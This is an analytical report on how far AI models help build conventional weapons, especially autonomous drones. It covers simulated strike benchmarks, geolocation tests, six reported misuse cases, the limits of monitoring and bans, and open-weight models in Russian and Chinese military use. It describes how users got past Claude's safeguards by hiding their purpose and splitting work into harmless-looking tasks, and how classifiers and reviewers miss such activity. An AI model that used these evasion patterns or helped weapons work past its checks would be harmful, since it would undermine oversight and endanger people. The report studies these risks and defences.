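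In the first test, the drone had to hit a vehicle, and the score was the strike rate, the share of launches that hit. The nine settings ranged from a parked car in bright colours to camouflaged vehicles, evasive drivers and roads with decoys. Each model had five trials of twelve launches in every setting, for a total of 540 launches per model.

Opus 5 hit the parked car on 80 per cent of launches, Kimi K3 on 15 per cent and Sonnet 5 on 5 per cent. Against a vehicle moving at road speed, Opus 5's rate fell to 47 per cent and no other model exceeded 20 per cent. When the vehicle had dull colours, Opus 5 hit it 8 per cent of the time and the others never did. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys.

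Dropping a payload was easier. Each flight carried three payloads and counted as a success if the median miss was five metres or less. All five models did well against a stationary target with a bullseye, but only Opus 5 had much success when the target weaved in gusty wind.

| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, high-visibility vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
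| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit a vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop a payload on a stationary target | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Drop a payload on a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Missed most |
| Drop a payload on a camouflaged, zigzagging car | 44% | 53% | 30% | Almost none | Almost none |
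| Drop a payload on a weaving target in gusts | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

The last test was to reach a destination when the satellite signal might be jammed or false. With a clean signal, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 got within five metres of the destination on about a third of flights, while Kimi K3's drone typically ended more than 100 metres away. All the models did badly when the signal was subtly wrong, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

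The strike rate probably understates how good the finished software was, because it includes early launches. A model that missed eight times and then hit four times in a row would score 33 per cent, although a weapon builder would care mainly about the final version. With only five trials per setting, the order of the two Mythos models means little, but the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is much too large to be luck.

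### Finding people from photographs and posts

Anthropic also tested models on work that intelligence analysts do before an attack, such as finding out where someone is. Mythos Preview located 6,000 holiday snaps and other photos from Flickr with a median error of 37 kilometres. In a separate study, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a street scene is, had a median error of 151 kilometres. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene. Kimi K3's median error was 385 kilometres, worse than the best players but far better than casual ones.

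A location estimate that is off by 37 kilometres is good enough to identify a city but useless for aiming a weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests do not closely resemble locating someone on a battlefield in near real time.

In another test, models had to work out which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person, and which people might interest an intelligence service. Speed may matter more than accuracy in this task. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to process a sample that a human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. An intelligence agency with millions of messages and too few analysts would gain a great deal from that speed. A small armed group would gain less unless it also had a large collection of data.

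### What the simulations left out

None of the drone tests involved a physical drone. The simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, which made the task easier in some ways and harder in others. The models also had no internet access or human partner, so Anthropic calls its results a lower bound. That is reasonable for the software, since a person could correct many of the weaker models' mistakes, but a real builder also has to get the parts, assemble them and find faults in the hardware.

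Anthropic also did not have people attempt the same drone tasks, and it says it did not measure uplift directly. An engineer with a textbook and some published code might have hit the parked car more or less often than Opus 5 did. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the model would have helped.

Anthropic sells four of the five models and uses the results to argue that democracies should protect their lead in advanced chips. Both interests are reasons to read the results with caution, although the results are also awkward for a company that forbids weapons work. Kimi K3, the open-weight model, trailed Opus 5 on every task but beat Sonnet 5 at hitting the parked car and at dropping payloads on a moving target. If Opus 5 refuses to help, a builder can still use Kimi K3 and loses only Opus 5's advantage over it.

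### Comparisons with people

The closest thing to a proper measurement of uplift is an experiment Anthropic ran in August 2025. The company randomly divided employees who were not robotics experts into two teams and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic reported that this team completed more tasks and worked faster on average.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) compared those teams with a newer model, Opus 4.7, working almost alone. On four tasks that both teams had finished, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181 minutes, while Opus 4.7 took less than ten. Neither the teams nor Opus 4.7 managed to program the dog to bring the ball back by itself, because that required finer control, but a researcher with more robotics experience did.

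Claude halved the time beginners needed in 2025, and the saving would probably be greater now. But there were only two teams, both from the company that makes Claude, and they started with a working factory-made robot, whereas someone building an attack drone has to make the robot first.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a test in which Andon Labs, a company that works with Anthropic, had 15 models from three developers write software for a drone to find and follow a person in an office. Andon split the task into five parts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat Andon's own software on four parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but on average it did so on only three. On a real drone, its software followed a person more closely than Andon's did, but it could not find its way between rooms and flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Andon's staff had used AI coding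 tools themselves, so the comparison shows how far a model can replace a skilled team but not how much it would help one.

In *DroneBench*, the aerospace engineer Holder reached a more sceptical conclusion about uplift from similar results. He gave models four drone-control problems in simulation, most of which had taken him an hour or two to solve. Claude's success rate rose from about 20 to 60 per cent in three months, and the newest model was released in early 2026. Even so, he does not think uplift is the main danger. The necessary knowledge fits into a few hundred lines of well-documented code, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated person could have done the same work in 2022. The harm a single drone can do is also limited, while a pathogen might do almost unlimited harm.

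Holder is probably right about basic flight control, which ArduPilot's users have been able to download for years. His argument is weaker for guiding a drone into a moving vehicle, which most of the models in Anthropic's tests did poorly. He also assumes that the person is motivated. If a job that used to take weeks of study takes an afternoon, less motivated people may attempt it too.

### Parts, testing and skilled people

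*AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes freelance reporter Matt Smith's attempt to build an autonomous attack drone with the help of four chatbots. He had little technical skill and used chalk in place of explosives. He got the targeting software working on a small computer in a day, but the drone took months. He waited for a kit that never came, worked from faulty wiring diagrams, put a wire in the wrong place and hired several people to help. On its first autonomous flight, the drone followed its route and then crashed.

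This was one man's attempt, and someone who already built drones as a hobby would have avoided most of his problems. But it shows why a model that greatly speeds up programming can speed up weapons development only slightly. Suppose a workshop needs ten months to develop a drone, two of them for programming. If a model makes the programming ten times faster, the project still takes more than eight months.

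*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists many obstacles that better code would not remove. American weapons makers have to avoid Chinese components, which one manufacturer said makes building a drone "literally 100 times more expensive". The average worker at one Ukrainian drone maker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. Testing accounts for about 15 per cent of the cost of developing a guided weapon. Ukrainian soldiers say that a drone pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Military vision models also have far less training data than self-driving cars do.

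Some of these bottlenecks depend on how much failure an army will accept. Before 2022, Ukraine took one or two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and it now sometimes takes two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." An insurgent group would presumably be at least as tolerant of failure. A shortage of motors or explosives is harder to overcome, and Anthropic says that researchers still need to find out whether AI can help with such material constraints.

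Better software can make a large difference once the drones exist. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the strikes remain imprecise. This AI runs on the drone and is not a chatbot that writes code. A Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each, so an army that can buy them does not need Claude to write the software. A chatbot would be more useful to a group that no reputable supplier will serve.

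### Who gains most

Since models help mainly with programming, they are most useful to groups that can already do everything else. Amateurs like Smith can use them to write software that would otherwise have been beyond them, but they still can't build the machine it would control. They may become dangerous in future, especially if ready-made drones become easier to reprogram, but for now they seem to gain the least.

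Armed groups with workshops and a supply of parts are in a better position to use commercial models. They may have people who can build a rocket but nobody who can write its guidance software, and engineers with that skill are hard to recruit. A model can give such a group a new ability, whereas a large state mostly gains speed. *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers, although its rocket test appears to have failed.

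Large states probably gain the most in total, because they can put each improvement into thousands of weapons and have enough analysts and engineers to use the models widely. But they often lose the time they save to slow testing and approval. The US Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, was contracted in 2012 and first flew about a year later. It then spent six years in development and testing before the Navy could use it on operations. Writing its software in half the time might not have made it ready much sooner. Ukraine approves weapons faster, so it would benefit sooner.

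Small contractors and wartime workshops seem to gain more for their size than any of these. They can build drones, test them and get feedback from soldiers, but can't afford many programmers. SpektreWorks, an American company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and its attack drone was in combat less than a year later. Steckler does not say that chatbots contributed to this, but a tool that did the work of several engineers would make a much bigger difference to a company of that size than to Lockheed Martin. Chatbots have also helped American service members without technical training write usable software for their own units, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airman explores whether novice coders can develop AI programs*.

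Restrictions on weapons work therefore hinder lawful contractors. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from GovAI, the research institute where Steckler works, argues that AI companies' safeguards make it harder for American drone developers to write military software. It proposes that companies give vetted defence firms access to coding tools with fewer guardrails, and warns that the US military may otherwise have to choose between Chinese open-weight models and less capable American ones.

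## Can a company that hosts its model detect and stop weapons work?

Safeguards that hinder lawful contractors may still be worth having if they also stop weapon builders whom no reputable company would serve. A company that hosts its model has a better chance of stopping them than most suppliers do. But it has to find a few weapon builders among millions of customers, some of whom do similar work for innocent reasons, before the builders have what they need.

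The best evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which covers six cases of conventional weapons work with Claude: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic presented this as a new form of misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

| Users | What they used Claude for | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
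| A cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket and two missile programmes | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Freelancers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulation, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Someone probably linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | Documents and some software for an anti-torpedo weapon | A proposal of more than 200 pages |
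| A Chinese military-industrial researcher | Software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions of a suite with about 16 modules |
| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Finding and ordering dual-use goods | At least one order described as shipped |
| A Chinese defence-intelligence writer | Briefings on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Reports for senior officials, one of them 23 pages long |

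Anthropic banned the accounts in all six cases. It says it found the four software projects through its own investigations into suspected weapons work, but it mostly doesn't explain what first made it suspicious. The six are the cases Anthropic picked as most notable, so they are not a complete count. The list leaves out an Iranian user who had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US warships.

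### The Russian drone swarm

In mid-May 2026, a small team in Russia began work on a swarm of kamikaze drones, which it called DronDoc or Serafim. The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test the software and save it directly to the team's files. The drones were supposed to share information and keep working together if some of them failed. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base, and other software would steer the drone to its target and detonate it. No human had to approve an attack, and the possible targets included people.

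The team trained its image-recognition software on footage of fighting in Ukraine and put Russian equipment on a list of friendly objects. In demonstrations, the team repeatedly used the same point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the target. Anyone who saw the whole project would almost certainly have understood its purpose.

It is harder to say how close the team came to a working weapon. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm*, it is unclear whether they went on to test it in the field. Matt Smith's long struggle with the hardware of his homemade attack drone suggests the swarm may still have needed a lot of work.

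Anthropic thinks the team members were freelancers who took both civilian and military jobs, not employees of the Russian state. They had ties to a regional university and claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) compares to the US agency DARPA. Anthropic could not verify the funding.

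Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group. Eight contained only ordinary freelance work, so an investigator could have read everything in them without finding any weapons work. The freelancers may have reused code from their civilian jobs in the swarm, but Anthropic does not report that they did.

### The Yemeni missiles and a borrowed autopilot

The cell in northern Yemen was more ambitious. Besides the guided rocket, it was working on a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres and on a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which coasts to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing what the first had written.

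This is the clearest of the six cases in which published software was reused in a weapons project. The cell took an open-source autopilot and used Claude to make it run on a small flight computer with the sort of chip found in phones. Claude also helped write and tune the control software and simulate flights. Anthropic does not name the autopilot, but the best-known ones, such as ArduPilot, come from civilian projects.

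The cell therefore combined published code with help from a hosted model. The ArduPilot developers refuse to advise weapon builders, but their refusal is now less of an obstacle because Claude can supply some of the same advice.

Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The cell hid the purpose of the software and spread its work over many sessions. It then test-fired a rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic found no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, but it could see little of the programme beyond the software.

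Commercial software can also reach a weapons programme through theft. Anthropic describes a separate Russian espionage group that used Claude to break into the systems of drone and component makers. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. Anthropic does not report that any of this software was found in a Russian drone.

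### Proposals, target lists and purchases

The anti-torpedo project was largely paperwork. The user had Claude draft a specification for the system that aims and times the weapon, and a long proposal meant for the Chinese navy. Claude criticised each draft of the proposal in the role of a hostile expert, and the user then revised it. Claude also wrote parts of the control software. The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence industry. Anthropic thinks the true employer was probably Chinese, but could not identify the company.

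The radar-jamming software was closer to use in a war. It estimated what an opponent's radars could detect, ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming aircraft to them over several days. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and air bases. Anthropic used account details and flagged messages to link the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The user had also connected the software to a model running on a private network, so the software could still use AI without Claude.

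The Moscow procurement manager used Claude for common office work. Claude drafted requests for quotes on goods that included German magnetometers (which measure magnetic fields), several thousand solar wafers for spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrew. The requests hid who the end users were, but Claude also wrote briefings to the manager's director that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. A supplier would have seen only the request, while Anthropic could also see the briefings, which gave it better evidence of the true end use than an exporter usually gets.

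Anthropic still found such work especially hard to spot, because each request looked "individually mundane". The briefings on microwave weapons were hard to spot for the same reason. Their author used public sources, as a journalist or an analyst at a Western think tank would. Anthropic was worried because the readers appeared to be senior Chinese officials.

In several of these cases, the user's location made the decision to ban easier. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, so it could close accounts there without first proving that the user was building a weapon. It could not ban a customer in Germany or Colorado on the basis of location alone.

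### How companies look for weapons work

Most monitoring starts with classifiers, programs that score a request or an answer for signs of forbidden content and can block it. Companies may add probes, which check the model's internal activity for warning signs. Investigators then examine suspicious accounts and compare them with others to decide whether the same people run them.

A case from Anthropic's biology work shows how these steps fit together. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that was giving dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

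Companies don't publish enough to show how often they detect and stop weapons work. In a separate study of hacking, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned in the year to March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations. The bans are evidence that Anthropic tries to stop hackers, but nobody knows how many it missed.

Claude's refusals are also part of the defence, and they work best against people who are open about their aims. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. The safeguards did less well when the developer split the work into smaller tasks that looked harmless. Weapons projects are easy to split this way because most of their code handles steering, filtering or measurement, without any reference to a warhead.

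Anthropic has since launched classifiers for powerful explosives and weapons development. These may catch more weapons work, but Anthropic's own cases involving biologists suggest a limit. In two of them, researchers were redesigning toxins that could become either painkillers or poisons, and the classifier let most of the work through by design. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such fields, and that it will have to check who its users are and offer the most sensitive abilities only to those it trusts.

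Customer checks, roughly as GovAI proposes, would help a drone company with a registered office and a defence contract. They would do less for a student or a volunteer in a wartime workshop, who may have no institution to vouch for them. The checks also have to verify what customers say about themselves. The anti-torpedo user had already claimed to be an American defence manufacturer, and would presumably have made the same claim on a form.

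### Ten million accounts and a hundred weapon builders

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if weapon builders are rare enough. Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million accounts do weapons work, and its detector catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 95 accounts that do weapons work and about 10,000 that don't.

The detector would find 95 of the 100 weapon builders. It would also flag 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,900 accounts, or about 10,000. A company that automatically banned every flagged account would therefore ban more than a hundred innocent customers for each weapon builder.

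A second check by human reviewers helps a great deal. If they recognised 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the innocent ones, about 86 weapon builders and 100 innocent customers would remain flagged. At 20 minutes per account, the review would take about 3,400 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year. A large AI company can easily afford that, so it can look for weapons work despite the classifier's many false alarms, as long as the classifier doesn't close accounts by itself.

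Real monitoring is more complicated than this example. Classifiers usually judge individual messages rather than whole accounts, so small error rates add up. A customer who sent 1,000 messages, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, would have a 63 per cent chance of triggering at least one. In practice, most false alarms would fall on customers whose harmless questions resemble weapons work. A student of rocketry or an engineer who inspects bridges with drones might trigger one every week, while someone who asks for recipes would hardly ever do so.

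Most of the harm from a strict detector falls on those engineers. A blocked answer may waste an afternoon, but a ban can cut a small company off from a tool it relies on every day. It therefore makes sense for the company hosting the model to block an answer on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before closing an account.

Investigators have a better chance of finding weapons work if they search where weapon builders are more likely to be. Anthropic took a similar approach in biology, examining 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Narrowing the search raised the share of worrying cases, but investigators still had to judge each one.

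The example also assumes a total number of weapon builders, which no company knows. Anthropic can count the weapon builders it caught but can't calculate what share of the total they were, because the ones it missed aren't marked as weapon builders in its records.

### What a ban can still stop

By the time Anthropic acted, most of these users had made considerable progress. The Russian freelancers started in mid-May and may have worked for as long as three and a half months, since Anthropic's report covers cases it disrupted up to August. The radar-jamming software had reached its twelfth version. The Yemeni cell had built a set of simulation tools that worked offline without Claude.

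Banning a user can't undo what they have already made with the model's help. Anthropic makes this point about a surveillance system that a consultant built with Claude for Mali's state intelligence service. The system ran on local computers with local models, so closing the consultant's account interrupted further development but left the system running.

Banned users may also return. The operator of the platform for biology researchers regained access within days of the ban and was developing the platform again within weeks. A ban is therefore more a delay than a permanent barrier, at least for users with money and patience.

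Still, weapons projects need continuing help. The Yemeni cell went back to Claude within hours of its failed test because it did not know what had gone wrong, and a ban at that moment would have taken away an assistant that had already worked on its code. Even an imperfect ban slows a small team, though it would affect a state laboratory with its own models less.

Late discovery can also help people outside the company. Anthropic says it passed information about the Yemeni cell to public and private partners, and warned other companies when a group had also used their products. A government that learns what a missile programme is struggling with may be able to do more about it than an AI company can. But Tucker (2026), in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones*, reports that the Trump administration is not acting on the companies' warnings.

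### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Anthropic found its cases partly by examining what customers typed. Cloud companies often promise customers not to do this, and Microsoft found in 2025 that it could see little as a result.

On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that intercepts communications, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Associated Press had also reported that year on Israel's use of Azure in the war, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and on 15 August the company announced a review.

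Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff the outcome on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's content and had looked only at its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. These showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s story. Microsoft then shut off certain storage and AI services to the unit but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

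Smith thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft had learned from a newspaper what was on its own computers. The obstacle he described was a promise to customers, but it had much the same effect as a technical barrier.

Microsoft's decision also came late. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to excerpts from the *Guardian* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the *Guardian*'s questions.

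This case involved surveillance rather than weapons development, but a cloud company would have the same trouble recognising weapons work. The Russian freelancers rented a server to train their models, and its owner may have seen only that a customer was using graphics processors and paying the bill. A company in that position can enforce its terms only when a journalist, an employee or a government tells it what the customer is doing.

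Most customers benefit from Microsoft's restraint, though it is easy to criticise after the fact. A hospital should not have to wonder whether its cloud supplier reads its files, and a Ukrainian drone maker has good reason to worry about who sees its designs. Anthropic observes that users inadvertently disclose secrets to its models, and that AI companies are gaining a view of threats that even governments lack. That view is useful against a missile cell, but in almost every other setting it is alarming that a company can see so much of what its users disclose.

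A reasonable compromise is to let automated systems scan for a few serious dangers and let staff read only what those systems flag. The company still has to keep some records for a while. Anthropic considers such records necessary for finding misuse, and a company that agrees to customers' demands to keep none gives up much of its ability to investigate.

### Taking the company's word

Almost everything outsiders know about the six weapons cases comes from Anthropic. For several of its hacking cases, the company published web domains and other technical traces that security researchers can look for independently. One of these cases also has outside support, because Microsoft had already described the same attack method in July. Anthropic has not published comparable traces for the weapons cases or released the conversations.

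There are good reasons to keep the conversations secret, since they might help someone else build missiles. But this means readers must rely on Anthropic's judgement about who the users were, and the press has sometimes been less careful than the company. Shalev's article points out that Anthropic's report never uses the word "Houthi", yet the article's own headline says that Houthis used AI to build weapons. The Associated Press was more cautious, referring to users in Houthi-held Yemen.

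Anthropic also has an interest in how people read its report. The cases make Claude look powerful and the company look vigilant. But a company that only wanted to impress would probably have left out the requests its safeguards missed and the fact that Claude wrote much of the code one platform used to send refused questions to other companies' models. These admissions make the report more believable, though they can't replace an outside check.

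Other AI companies have published accounts of misuse, but the best-known ones don't concern the design of conventional weapons. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) notes that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all reported in 2026 that state-sponsored hackers had exploited their models. OpenAI blocked a network of accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-war Russian Telegram channel, as The Insider reported in February.

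Weapon builders have probably used other companies' models as well as Claude. Some of the people Anthropic caught were also using other companies' products, and ChatGPT and Gemini can write control software too. The other companies may have found similar cases and told only the authorities, or they may not have looked as hard. Customers and voters can't tell which. A company that publishes nothing attracts less criticism than one that admits a missile cell got past its safeguards.

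## What control remains once code or model weights are public?

Someone who loses a Claude account over weapons work can download an open-weight model and continue without a company monitoring their use. The model's developer can't take back that copy, but it can still decide what to publish next, and it can sue if the licence forbids weapons work and it can find the user. How much this matters depends on whether armies build weapons with published models. The evidence that they do is much stronger for models that recognise objects in images than for chatbots.

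### ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot based on Llama

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had based on Meta's Llama. They came from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese army's leading research body. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on the paper for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

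The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning Llama to answer questions on military subjects. They wanted it to process intelligence and support operational decisions, and hoped to try it later in strategic planning and command. This is military work, but not weapons development. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper that came closer to weapons development, in which two researchers at AVIC, China's state aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne jamming.

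ChatBIT was built on a small, old model with 13 billion parameters. Reuters called the model Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, so it was probably that earlier version. By June 2024, Meta had released two newer generations. The researchers fine-tuned the model on only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch, but she had good reason to doubt the results. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat some models about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. They also did not say whether anyone was using ChatBIT.

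Meta's terms banned military use, espionage and weapons development. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had few ways to enforce the policy because its models were public. The same month, Meta exempted US defence agencies from the ban. Outsiders knew about ChatBIT only because its makers had published a paper, which the makers of a secret project would not have done.

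### Chinese open models in the Chinese army

China's army now has good domestic models and less reason to use Llama. Reuters saw a dozen army tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Neither company answered questions about military use. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

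Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* quotes a March 2025 tender from a unit in Anhui Province for a cyber range, a closed network for practising hacking, that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack". Two committees of the US House of Representatives published further records in November 2026. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the army sought servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, and had explored several Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi, for writing software on isolated networks.

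A tender shows what an army wants to buy, and the army may get less. Most of these documents also concern hacking exercises, software or paperwork, including medical records. The Decoder's *Reuters* summarises the news agency's wider review of papers, patents and tenders. Its mention of robot dogs and drone swarms that recognise targets is the nearest thing here to weapons work.

Military use of a public model need not break its licence. The licence for DeepSeek's R1 allows any use, so it has no weapons clause for an army to violate. Even if a Chinese company included such a clause, it would be very unlikely to sue China's army for violating it.

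### What Russia takes from published models

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a CSIS study from April, uses official documents, Russian media and leaders' statements, more than 150 Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Many of the channels belong to engineers and volunteers who build equipment for the war. Together, these sources provide good evidence about drones that Ukraine has captured, but weaker evidence about software inside Russian institutions.

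Bondar concludes that Russia builds military and civilian applications on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek rather than trying to train the most advanced models itself. However, none of the study's four case studies describes a drone that runs one of these language models. In the summary of an earlier CSIS report, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, Bondar writes that Russian developers adapt open models for military use, but the report's evidence comes largely from the civilian job market, and Bondar only predicts that the army "will likely" use the same tools. Russian military experts rated their AI for text at 1 to 3 on a nine-point scale of technical maturity, which means early research, and the army had no certified system in use.

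It is plausible that Russia's army uses Llama or Qwen, but CSIS has not shown that it does. The Russian freelancers whom Anthropic banned had planned to put a small language model on each drone, which suggests that others may be trying the same thing.

The evidence on vision models is better. Russian experts rate their image recognition at 6 to 9 on the same scale, and Ukraine has taken apart drones that use it. The V2U, a small attack drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms, reportedly runs YOLOv5, one of the programs that other developers released after Joseph Redmon gave up his research. YOLOv5's public licence, like ArduPilot's, does not forbid use in weapons, so its publisher would have no ban to enforce.

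Bondar thinks that the V2U drone probably chooses its own targets. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had none, so nobody could have steered them in flight. They could still have been flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch, so the missing modems alone don't prove that they chose their targets. In Bondar's most striking example, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route in May 2025 to attack a gathering of vehicles and civilians. But that was before the modems disappeared, so an operator might have redirected them. The US Army's training and modernisation command, T2COM (2025), was less impressed than Bondar and judged Russia's use of AI-enabled weapons varied but insufficient.

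### Chips in recovered drones

Bondar also studied the electronics, using a Ukrainian military intelligence database of more than 5,350 components from Russian weapons. Of these, 705 came from drones and could help run AI. Companies headquartered in the United States made more than half of them.

| Component | Number recovered | Share from US-based companies |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
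| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |

These figures are a poor guide to how many Russian drones use AI. Bondar counted every processor that could in theory run AI, along with sensors that may only keep a drone level, and acknowledges that these parts don't prove autonomy. The figures also group components by where the manufacturer has its headquarters, not by who sold them to Russia. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the components, yet China has become the main route for Western chips into Russia. The V2U combines an American Nvidia Jetson Orin computer with a Chinese circuit board, motors and batteries.

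### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In the *New York Times* report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) writes that the drone selected its own target. Dubow (2026) relies on that report in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, whose headline adds the claim that the drone was the first of its kind.

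In Kramer's more limited account, people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and Ukrainian officials and experts believe that it then selected where to strike, most likely a propane tank. It hit a wall first, so the attack did not show whether it could find a tank. A weapon that selects an aim point at a place its operators have chosen is less autonomous than one that roams in search of victims, but these operators had no way to stop the drone if people were standing there.

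Ukrainian investigators found that the drones in these attacks had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas. They reported that the computer's unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain and code listing the objects the drone was meant to attack. If they are right, this is stronger evidence of autonomy than a missing modem, but all of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news site, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article it summarizes. The reporters photographed computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures.

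The Zaporizhzhia attack may not have been the first such killing either. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a *New Scientist* report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that its autonomous drones had killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Bondar made the narrower claim to Kramer that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

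Kramer does not identify the software that recognised the tanks. It may have been a version of YOLO or something the Russians wrote themselves. The strike is therefore good evidence that a cheap commercial computer was used in a weapon, but not that a published model was.

### What a developer can do after a breach

A developer whose licence forbids use in weapons has to discover a breach before it can act. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that users can adapt and rename an open model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. If a developer suspected that a chatbot was built on its model, it could compare the chatbot's answers with the model's or look for a watermark, but it could do neither if the chatbot ran on an army's closed network. In practice, the developer would probably have to wait for evidence to appear in a research paper, a tender or the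 wreckage of a drone.

The developer would then have to prove that the weapon contains its model and that the licence covers the use. ChatBIT would have been an easy case, because the researchers named the model they used and described ChatBIT's military purpose. If someone has retrained a vision model and compressed it to fit on a drone, the developer might need the weights from the drone, and only an enemy army is likely to have recovered those.

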